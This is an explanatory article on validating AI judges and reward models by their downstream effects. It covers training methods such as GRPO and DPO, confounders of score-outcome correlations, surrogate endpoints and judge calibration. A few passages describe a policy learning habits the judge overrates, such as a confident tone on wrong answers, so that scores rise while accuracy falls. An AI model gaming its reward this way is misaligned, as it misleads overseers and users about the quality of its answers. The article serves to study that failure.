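# Interventional and observational evidence that an AI judge improves the models it trains or selects

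## What does it mean to validate an AI judge by its downstream results?

An AI judge is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. It may be a general-purpose language model following a written prompt, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed for evaluating chatbots. It may also be a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The judge's scores can replace human ratings in an evaluation. Developers can also use them to train a second model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, or to select which of its answers reach a user.

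Validating a judge means giving reasons to trust its scores, and the direct way is to check them one output at a time. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several people rate each output, the evaluator merges their ratings into a single "gold label", and the judge passes if its ratings agree with those labels often enough.

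The labels often do not exist. Rating instructions leave room for interpretation, and careful raters can disagree for good reasons, for example about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. Guerdan and colleagues treat such outputs as having more than one correct rating. Cost is another obstacle, because accurate estimates of human preference take many labels, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Open-ended work such as medical consultation typically has no answer key, which is why developers turned to judges there.

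The alternative is to look at what happens when somebody uses the judge. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether training with it produces a good language model. The downstream outcome is the final measurement, such as human votes or accuracy on an exam. This approach still needs a trusted measure, called a gold evaluator, but only for the finished policies, not for every output the judge scores along the way.

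Downstream evidence can be observational or interventional. Observational evidence is an association between judge scores and outcomes when researchers did not control which judge was used on which policy. Interventional evidence is a difference in outcomes that researchers produced by changing the judge or its signal while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Telling the two apart requires some detail about how a judge affects a policy.

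### How a judge acts on a policy

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. If R(s) is the judge's score for an answer s and g(s) is the gold evaluator's, the expected result is E[g(argmax R(s))], the average gold score of the answer the judge scores highest. Only the judge's top choice affects this result, so the order in which it ranks the other n − 1 answers doesn't matter.

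Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does change the weights, using a fixed set of answer pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, but a judge can supply the preferences instead. In the recipe of Frick and colleagues, the starting model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the answer with the judge's highest score becomes the "chosen" one, and a random draw from the ranking supplies the "rejected" one. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

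loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the policy in training gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs built this way depend only on the order of the judge's scores, so two judges that rank every set of answers the same way will produce the same dataset, even if their scores differ.

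Reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training. The policy writes answers, the judge's scores become rewards, and an update shifts the policy towards the better-rewarded answers. The cycle then repeats with new answers. A reward can combine several judgments instead of relying on a single overall score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which a rubric lists weighted criteria for each question and the judge returns true or false on each one. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights.

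*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy (the model being trained) using each action's advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. For a language model, the actions are the pieces of text it generates. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also removes any incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of rewards cannot move the policy very far. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected outcome. Developers have to train it alongside the policy, and it is typically about as large.

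Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. If r_i is the reward for answer i and r stands for all the rewards in the group, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four answers with rewards 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 would give exactly the same advantages, and so would 80, 60, 60 and 40. A judge that marks everything five points too low therefore does no damage under GRPO, provided it is equally harsh on every answer to the same question. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and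 the group gives the policy nothing to learn from, as *RePO* (2025) points out. (The formula alone would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.)

GRPO uses only the differences in score among answers to the same question, so a judge could be very good at telling strong models from weak ones and still contribute nothing to GRPO training.

### Potential outcomes

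Statisticians define the effect of a treatment using potential outcomes, a notation that Wager (2024), in *Causal Inference*, credits to Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974. Each unit has a potential outcome for every treatment it might receive, including those it never gets. Here the unit is a starting policy and the treatment is a judge. Y(j) is the downstream outcome if developers train the policy with judge j, and Y(k) is the outcome if they train the same policy with judge k, with the same prompts, algorithm and budget. The effect on that policy of using j rather than k is Y(j) − Y(k).

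One training run reveals only one of those two numbers. The average effect, E[Y(j) − Y(k)], is the mean of the differences over all the starting policies of interest, and a well-designed comparison can estimate it even when the individual differences are unknown. An average can hide individual effects that cancel out. Hernán and Robins (2024), in a textbook also titled *Causal Inference*, give an example of 20 patients in which a treatment saves six, kills six and makes no difference to the rest, so the average effect is zero.

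The notation rests on two assumptions. First, "judge j" must refer to one specific combination of model, prompt, rubric, scale and rule for turning verdicts into rewards. Switching the same model from true-or-false verdicts to marks out of ten gives a different treatment. Second, the outcome for one policy must not depend on which judges trained the others. Rank among the models in the same study violates this assumption, since a policy can fall in rank just because the others improved, which cannot happen with accuracy on a fixed test.

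### Three meanings of "valid"

People who call a judge valid on the strength of downstream results may be answering any of three questions.

The weakest test of a judge is **prediction**, which requires only that its scores predict outcomes. Let S be the average score the judge gives a policy's outputs, and let Y be an outcome measured later. The scores predict Y if E[Y | S = s], the average outcome among policies with score s, rises as s rises. This formula contains no potential outcomes, and it can hold even if the judge influenced nothing. Prediction is enough for a team that wants to forecast which of several finished models will do well in an expensive human evaluation. It is also nearly enough for best-of-n selection, because choosing an existing answer does not alter it, but the scores must predict outcomes among answers to the same prompt, especially those the judge scores highest.

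**Comparison.** A developer who has two judges, j and k, and must train with one of them needs to know whether E[Y(j) − Y(k)] is positive. A positive difference does not make j a good judge, because k could do harm and j could just do less of it.

**Information.** Is E[Y(j) − Y(j₀)] positive, where j₀ is judge j with its information destroyed, for example by shuffling its scores among the answers? This comparison subtracts any improvement from training that doesn't depend on what the judge can tell about the policy's answers.

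The comparison and information questions fit together by simple algebra:

Y(j) − Y(k) = [Y(j) − Y(j₀)] − [Y(k) − Y(k₀)] + [Y(j₀) − Y(k₀)]

The first two brackets measure what each judge's information adds. The last measures the effect of the judges' other differences, such as how often they give tied scores. Shuffling scores within a group doesn't change the number of ties, and under GRPO a judge that often gives every response in a group the same score leaves fewer groups to learn from. So one judge can beat another without being better informed about quality.

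### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to train four starting policies, A to D, to solve mathematics problems. It uses GRPO, and every run also includes a round of training on worked solutions, which raises accuracy regardless of the rewards.

Judge j rewards polished writing. More capable policies write more polished answers, but when one policy answers the same problem several times, its polished attempts are correct no more often than its rough ones. Judge k checks the arithmetic and ranks a policy's answers to each problem against one another, so its average score is the same for every policy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including outcomes that no real team could observe from a single run of each policy.

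| Policy | Before training | Judge j's average score (0–10) | Y(j) | Y(j₀) | Y(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 44 | 45 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 54 | 53 | 59 |
| C | 60 | 7 | 64 | 65 | 68 |
| D | 70 | 8 | 74 | 73 | 75 |
| Mean | 55 | 6 | 59 | 59 | 63 |

Prediction, comparison and information can give different results for the same judge and the same set of policies. Judge j predicts well, since its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the policies' accuracy after training with it. But average accuracy is 59 after training with j and 63 after training with k, so E[Y(j) − Y(k)] is −4 points. The information in j's scores has no effect on the average, which stays at 59 when the scores are shuffled.

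Judge k shows the reverse pattern. Its average score is the same for all four policies, so it can't be used to predict which will do best. Yet k wins the comparison by 4 points, and if shuffling its scores would also leave the policies at 59 on average, the whole margin comes from the information in those scores. The prediction question is misleading here because it compares policies, while GRPO uses differences between one policy's answers to the same problem. A correlation calculated within those sets of answers would have favoured k.

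A team that had used only judge j might also be satisfied because average accuracy rose from 55 to 59 after training with it, but those 4 points came from the worked solutions.

Now suppose nobody planned a comparison, and the owners of C and D happened to pick judge j while the owners of A and B picked k. The average outcome in the records is 69 with j and 54.5 with k, so j appears to be 14.5 points better when it is actually 4 points worse. The policy's starting strength is a confounder, which is a factor that affects both the choice of judge and the outcome and so creates an association between them that is not an effect. A factor that affects both the judge's scores and the outcome is also a confounder. In a medical illustration from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, but deaths are more common among people who take it because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients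 already in danger.

Randomly assigning judges to policies breaks the link between the confounder and the choice of judge. Strong policies are then no more likely to get j than k, and the same applies to confounders that nobody has thought of. Hernán and Robins call the resulting groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would have been the same if the groups had swapped treatments. In the example, there are six ways to assign j to two policies and k to the other two. These assignments produce differences in average accuracy from −22.5 to +14.5 points, and the mean difference equals the true average effect of −4 points. Randomisation is therefore right on average, but with four policies a single assignment can be badly wrong, and one of the six reproduces the misleading records above.

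Unlike doctors, who cannot copy a patient, developers can train one copy of policy A with judge j and another with judge k. Any difference in the results then cannot come from the starting policy, but it can still come from chance, because training depends on a random seed. Two copies trained with the same judge but different seeds will usually finish with somewhat different accuracy. In a real experiment, each entry under Y(j) and Y(k) would therefore be a range of possible results, and the average effect is an average over seeds as well as policies.

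## What else could explain a correlation between judge scores and later outcomes?

Matched copies of a policy are expensive to train, so much of the published evidence on judges is observational. A researcher collects a judge's scores and an outcome for the same models or answers, then reports how closely the two agree. They can agree for reasons other than the judge's ability to recognise a good answer.

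### Three observational designs

One design compares finished models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-judge 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The users' votes give one ranking of the nine models involved, and each judge's verdicts give another. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judges' taus ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of models, the two best judges reversed two each and the worst reversed 15. Agreement on single battles was much lower. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, never exceeded 0.30, even for the judges with the best rankings. Those judges could still rank the models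 well because averaging over many battles cancels many individual errors. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which also uses Chatbot Arena as its human reference, reports an average tau of only 0.48.

A second design follows one training run. Developers save copies of the policy's weights (checkpoints) at intervals, have the judge score each checkpoint's answers, and plot the scores against exam accuracy.

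The third uses a product's logs. The judge scores answers that users have already received, and the researcher compares the scores with what those users did next, such as clicking a thumbs-up or asking the same question again.

### General capability

Stronger models get higher scores from almost any judge. They also win more votes, pass more exams and write more working code. Capability therefore raises both the judge's score and the outcome, as in the earlier example, where judge j rewarded only polished writing.

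In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly general capability correlates with a judge's scores and with human ratings. They combined chat models' results on 12 benchmarks into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. It had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's human ratings. If capability were the only link between MT-Bench scores and Arena ratings, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of those two numbers, 0.49.

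More recent figures are similar. In *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings of ten models had correlations of 0.95 with WildBench and 0.85 with Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a judge to rate chat answers. The ratings also had correlations of 0.82 with SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, and 0.77 with GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks of all kinds. A correlation of 0.7 between a judge and an outcome is therefore about typical for two tests of AI models.

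A correlation between judge scores and later outcomes can mean little for a particular decision. In a hypothetical example, three families of models differ in size, and each contains three versions that developers fine-tuned in different ways.

| Family | Judge's average scores (versions 1, 2, 3) | Human win rates in % (versions 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| P (small) | 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 32, 26, 32 |
| Q (medium) | 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 | 46, 58, 46 |
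| R (large) | 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 | 72, 66, 72 |

The correlation between judge scores and win rates is 0.92 across all nine models but exactly zero within each family. If a team let the judge pick one version from each family, the chosen models would have win rates of 32, 46 and 72, an average of 50. Random picks would also average 50, and perfect picks would average 54. The judge's scores separate large models from small ones, a difference the team already knew about, but don't show which fine-tuning worked.

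Besides comparing models within a family, researchers can adjust for capability statistically, as two studies of ordinary benchmarks did. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between tasks across 45 models, which fell to 0.09 after adjustment for each model's general ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight related tasks. After they adjusted for model size, family and other benchmark scores, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. However, with only 23 models and so many adjustments, the test had little statistical power and could have missed real correlations. For a few of the tasks, the commonsense scores still improved forecasts for model families that were not used to fit the forecasting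 model.

### Length and style

Judge scores may correlate with later votes because both the judge and the voters favor long, heavily formatted answers. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. The models' median answer length correlated at 0.78 with their human ratings, so a judge that only counted words would have predicted those ratings about as well as GPQA scores did.

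Whether length is a confounder depends on why people vote for longer answers. If the extra length holds useful detail, a judge that rewards it is rewarding quality. If voters skim and reward the look of effort, training on the judge's scores will produce padding, and the votes will go up anyway. Vote data alone can't distinguish these cases. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed arena, points out that an earlier attempt to adjust Chatbot Arena's ratings for style changed the ranking, but that nobody could tell whether the adjustment had removed a bias or a real sign of quality. In the study's own results, bold text and varied vocabulary are the most stable correlates of winning.

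Adjusting for style also leaves some of the association between ratings and answer length in place. *RSI Arena*'s style controls shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 rating points to 208, but the adjusted ratings still had a correlation of 0.72 with length, which may be because more capable models write more.

### Prompt difficulty

In logged answers, the prompt is often the largest confounder. Hard questions get worse answers from every model. If the judge gives lower scores to answers to hard questions, its scores will correlate with later outcomes even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

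*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) provides a clear example from machine translation. It compared 26 automatic metrics with human ratings of English-to-German translations. One metric was a decoy that was given the English sentence but not the translation. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.26 with the human ratings, which placed it 13th, ahead of BLEU (0.15), a long-established metric that compares translations with a reference. The decoy gave every translation of the same sentence the same score, so its correlation among those translations was zero.

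*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separates two kinds of association between a judge's scores and true quality. An answer's score is the average score of all the answers to its prompt plus the answer's departure from that average. True quality can be split the same way. The between-prompt association links the two averages, and the within-prompt association links the two departures. A correlation over all answers mixes these associations, but best-of-n selection and GRPO use only the departures in score.

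Landesberg gives an example with four candidate answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is their average, about 0.74. The example can be extended with a harder prompt whose four answers are each 0.60 worse: 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. If the judge gives 8 out of 10 to every answer to the first prompt and 2 out of 10 to every answer to the second, its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality over the eight answers, but using them to choose an answer to either prompt is no better than choosing at random.

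Real judges show a less extreme gap between overall and within-prompt correlation. Landesberg took 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, as the judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from agreement between the two sets of scores on which prompts had good answers.

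The judge was correspondingly poor at selecting answers, capturing 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Ties caused much of the loss, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61% in a test with two candidates, though that test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter trial with four candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. In a small pilot of 24 prompts, where all the candidates came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the captured share was 2%.

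The between-prompt part can still be useful when a developer filters a training set, because the developer keeps the best answers from many prompts at once and needs to know which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models keep the top 30% of a pool of answers, then repeated the selection after subtracting a prompt-level average from every score. The subtraction left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human helpfulness rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. On a second set of ratings, though, prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores and almost none of the variation in the human ratings, so prompt-level differences in a judge's scores don't always reflect anything people noticed.

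### Training time

Judge scores and later outcomes can correlate simply because most measures of a model's quality improve during training. Suppose five checkpoints, numbered 1 to 5, have exam accuracies of 40, 46, 50, 53 and 55%, and the judge scores them 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0. The correlation between score and accuracy is 0.98. The checkpoint number has exactly the same correlation with accuracy, because the judge's score rises by half a point at each checkpoint, so the scores predict accuracy no better than the checkpoint number does.

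Comparing changes between checkpoints is a stricter test than comparing levels. Accuracy rose by 6, 4, 3 and 2 points between checkpoints while the judge's score rose by 0.5 each time, so the score didn't indicate which gains were larger. But changes between neighbouring checkpoints are small and noisy. The five checkpoints also aren't independent, because each one depends on the training before it. If the same judge supplied the rewards, training should raise its score whether or not accuracy improves.

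The problem also affects comparisons of finished models released over several years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between almost any two measures.

### Selection of models and answers

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, and including very bad ones can inflate it. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a contest in which 75 search systems retrieved passages to answer queries. UMBRELA, a judge that grades how relevant each passage is, had ranked the systems almost as human assessors did, with a tau of 0.89. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means the judge and the humans ordered roughly one pair in four differently. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because people had assessed only 27 queries.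 But *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a similar pattern in translation metrics, whose correlations with human ratings reached 0.9 over many systems and dropped markedly among the best few.

The same thing happens with answers. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the Chatbot Arena sample, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers, which is what developers need when they use a judge to refine an already good policy.

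Selection can also hide a judge's usefulness. If a product shows users only the answer its judge scores highest, low-scoring answers have no outcomes. The remaining scores cover a narrow range, which shrinks the correlation. Selection can even reverse the correlation's sign. Suppose a company releases a model if it scores well with the judge or in a human pilot. Among the released models, a low judge score implies a good pilot result, so the two measures will tend to correlate negatively even if they were uncorrelated across all the models the company built.

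### A judge that helped to build the systems it grades

Search systems increasingly use a language model as a judge to grade the passages they retrieve, then move the best-graded ones to the top. If only some systems on a leaderboard do this, the grading step raises their judge scores directly and may also raise their quality, so part of the correlation reflects which systems used a judge.

Clarke and Dietz simulated every system in the contest adopting the practice. They re-ranked each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then evaluated the results with both UMBRELA and the human assessments. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessments. Once every system has sorted its passages by the judge's grades, few deductions remain under those grades, and the judge's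 scores don't reflect much of the remaining difference between systems.

Yet the re-ranking consistently improved the systems, according to the human assessments. The judge was therefore useful for selecting passages, even though it was nearly useless for ranking the systems that had used it. A researcher who looked only at the final correlation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the judge's effect.

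In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz calls the longer-term process a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers check a judge against humans on existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them, so the original check no longer applies to what the judge is grading. Dietz therefore argues that every evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgments. According to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, switching judges or combining several gives little protection because developers can build those into their systems too.

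### Bias shared by the judge and the outcome measure

When the outcome is also a language model's verdict, the judge and the outcome measure may share preferences learned from similar training data, and those preferences raise both scores. In a study of healthcare chatbots, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), two language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other and about 0.13 with human annotators. Using one judge as the gold evaluator for the other would have overestimated its agreement with people about threefold. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

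Han and Kim also found overlapping disagreement. Three judges from different companies all contradicted the human vote in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each battle had only one voter, and when that person makes an odd choice, every competent judge will disagree with it. Odd votes average out when results are combined for each pair of models, and at that level the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Han and Kim therefore don't treat the overlap as proof of a common bias.

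Human outcomes avoid the biases that only models share, but tastes that models and people have in common, such as a liking for bold text, could still explain a correlation.

### What a correlation is good for

A team with ten candidate judges and a few thousand rated answers can compare the judges' correlations without training anything, and drop the worst before paying for experiments. For best-of-n or GRPO, the relevant measure is the within-prompt correlation, calculated on answers as similar to each other as those the policy will produce. Landesberg tested five judges on a shared set of prompts. The judge with the lowest within-prompt correlation (0.23) captured 19% of the possible improvement, and the one with the highest (0.70) captured 69%, though the other three didn't rank in exactly the same order on both measures. As a rough guide for choosing among four answers in that data, a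 judge needed a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half of the possible improvement, and recalibrating its scores made almost no difference to the share.

Finding no correlation can be more informative than finding one. Most of the confounders above push correlations up, so a judge that still shows none has usually failed an easy test. In Han and Kim's study, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 pairs of models that human votes clearly separated, and it was right on seven of those 14. This result is enough reason not to use GPT-6 Luna to rank models.

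A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a judge's scores are unrelated to later outcomes. *RSI Arena* notes that with only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A correlation of 0.4 from such a sample is therefore weak evidence either way. A narrow range of scores can also produce a low correlation. And a judge that fails to rank models may still work well for GRPO, as judge k did.

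## Can statistical adjustment make logged data causal evidence?

Medical trials that count deaths are slow and expensive, so researchers have long used measures that change sooner, such as blood pressure, as surrogates for the outcome they care about. An AI judge's score is likewise a surrogate for expert ratings or user votes. Statisticians have studied when a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome, and evaluators of language models have begun to borrow their methods.

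### Surrogate outcomes

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what it lets a trial test. If researchers test whether a treatment affects the surrogate, the result must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice's working criterion is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the true outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

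P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Prentice wrote this in terms of death rates over time, and added that S must have some bearing on Y. The average outcome under a treatment is

E[Y | T] = Σₛ E[Y | S = s, T] · P(S = s | T)

Under the criterion, E[Y | S = s, T] is the same for every treatment, so two treatments can differ in average outcome only if they differ in how often each value of S occurs.

A correlation between S and Y does not establish this. Among people who have had a heart attack, those with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned each patient to the drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After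 ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, although doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent such deaths.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this pattern the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They show that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several formal criteria. One cause is a direct effect, in which the treatment changes the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a treatment that affects survival through toxicity.

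Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. The criterion is so demanding that a guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes it as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

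### Training acts on the surrogate itself

For a judge, the treatment is the policy that writes the answers, S is the judge's score and Y is the answer's true quality. Prentice's criterion requires that answers with the same score be equally good on average, whichever policy wrote them.

The drug helps partly by lowering blood pressure, which is on the causal path to the disease. A judge's score, by contrast, is a second measurement of an answer that is already good or bad, so raising the score doesn't improve the answer. Training also rewards anything that raises the score, including habits that the judge overrates. As those habits spread, a score of 8 no longer indicates the same quality as it did before training.

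Suppose a policy gets high scores on 40% of its answers, and that 80% of its high-scoring answers and 30% of its low-scoring ones are correct, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Training with the judge raises the share of high scores to 90%. If Prentice's criterion held, accuracy would now be 75%. But if the policy has learned a confident tone that the judge scores highly even when the answer is wrong, perhaps only 45% of its high-scoring answers are correct. Accuracy is then 43.5%, lower than before training, although high-scoring answers are still correct more often than low-scoring ones. Gao and colleagues measured how far scores and quality diverge in this way as training or selection continues.

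The criterion can fail even if the policy doesn't learn to exploit the judge. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, whichever policy wrote them. If half of a policy's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them, and two thirds of the passes and a quarter of the fails are correct. If training then raises accuracy to 70%, the pass rate rises only to 68%, and applying the old proportions gives an estimated accuracy of 53%. The estimated gain is 3 points instead of 20 because correct answers are now more common among both the passes and the fails.

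### Calibrating a judge and checking the calibration

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, replace Prentice's criterion with a weaker condition that a small number of trusted labels can check.

Their method begins with a base policy's answers to a set of prompts. The judge scores every answer, and a trusted but expensive evaluator labels a random sample, typically 5% to 25%. The labelled answers are used to fit a calibration function f, which converts a judge score into an expected label. The simplest version uses isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing curve closest to the labels. If answers scoring 6, 7 and 8 have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, and each score has equally many answers, the curve gives 0.5 for a score of 6 and 0.65 for both 7 and 8. A fuller version combines the score with the answer's length before fitting the curve, so it can discount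 high scores the judge gave for length.

Calibration is useful because average raw scores can rank policies wrongly even when Prentice's criterion holds. Suppose answers scoring 0, 5 and 10 have an average quality of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for every policy. A policy whose answers all score 5 has an average quality of 0.8. A policy that scores 10 on 55% of its answers and 0 on the rest has a higher average score, 5.5, but an average quality of only 0.54. Averaging the calibrated scores f instead of the raw scores gives the correct average quality for both policies.

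To evaluate a new policy, the evaluator has it answer the same prompts, scores the answers with the judge and averages f over them. The error in this estimate follows from a simple identity. For a policy π,

E_π[Y] − E_π[f] = E_π[Y − f]

The left side is the policy's true value minus its estimated value. The right side is the mean residual, the average amount by which the trusted label exceeds the calibrated score. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting roughly 50 to 200 labels for each new policy and testing whether its mean residual is zero. The evaluator keeps the calibration if it is, and otherwise recalibrates with that policy's own labels or declines to report a value. In the pass-or-fail example above, the mean residual after training would be about 0.17, which a sample of this size would usually detect.

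The test is less reliable for small biases. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.02, so the test would usually miss a true bias of 0.02. Many of the differences developers want to measure are no larger than that. Errors can also cancel, giving a mean residual of zero. For example, the calibration could overrate the highest-scoring answers and underrate the others, which would leave the policy's average correct but make the judge a poor choice for best-of-n selection.

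### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a new random seed (the "clone"), the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately poor answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels.

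Calibration with answer length put 94.4% of policy pairs in the right order, compared with 90.9% for raw judge scores, averaged over many combinations of sample size and share of answers labelled. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately poor policy. If both methods always ranked it last, accuracy on the other six pairs was about 91% with calibration and 85% with raw scores. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of the answers, the calibrated method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with $55 for labelling every answer.

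Calibration affected the estimated values more than the ranking. It reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding the deliberately poor policy. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the true value, while those that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95% of the time.

The calibration failed for the deliberately poor policy. Its calibrated scores were much too high (mean residual −0.31), although it still ranked last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own code and overrated it by 0.065.

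Another test showed that calibration depends on the mix of good and bad answers, as in the pass-or-fail example. About 51% of the test cases were labeled positive. When 30% of the calibration cases were positive, the estimates were 0.14 too low, and when 70% were, they were 0.14 too high. An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates on positive and negative cases, kept its average bias below 0.007 throughout. But it assumes that those error rates are the same for every policy, and when the two mixes matched, its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide as calibration's.

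Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, the experiment shows only that a cheap OpenAI model, after calibration, can predict the verdicts of an expensive one. Any bias the two models share would appear in both the scores and the labels, so no residual test could reveal it. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the trusted label measures what people actually want. The data can't show whether that is true, or whether the calibration holds for policies, user groups or later periods that have no labels of their own.

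### Reusing old answers

The calibrated estimates above needed new answers from every policy. Off-policy estimation tries to avoid even that by reweighting answers already in the logs. If policy π₀ wrote answer a to prompt x, its weight in an estimate for a new policy π is

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

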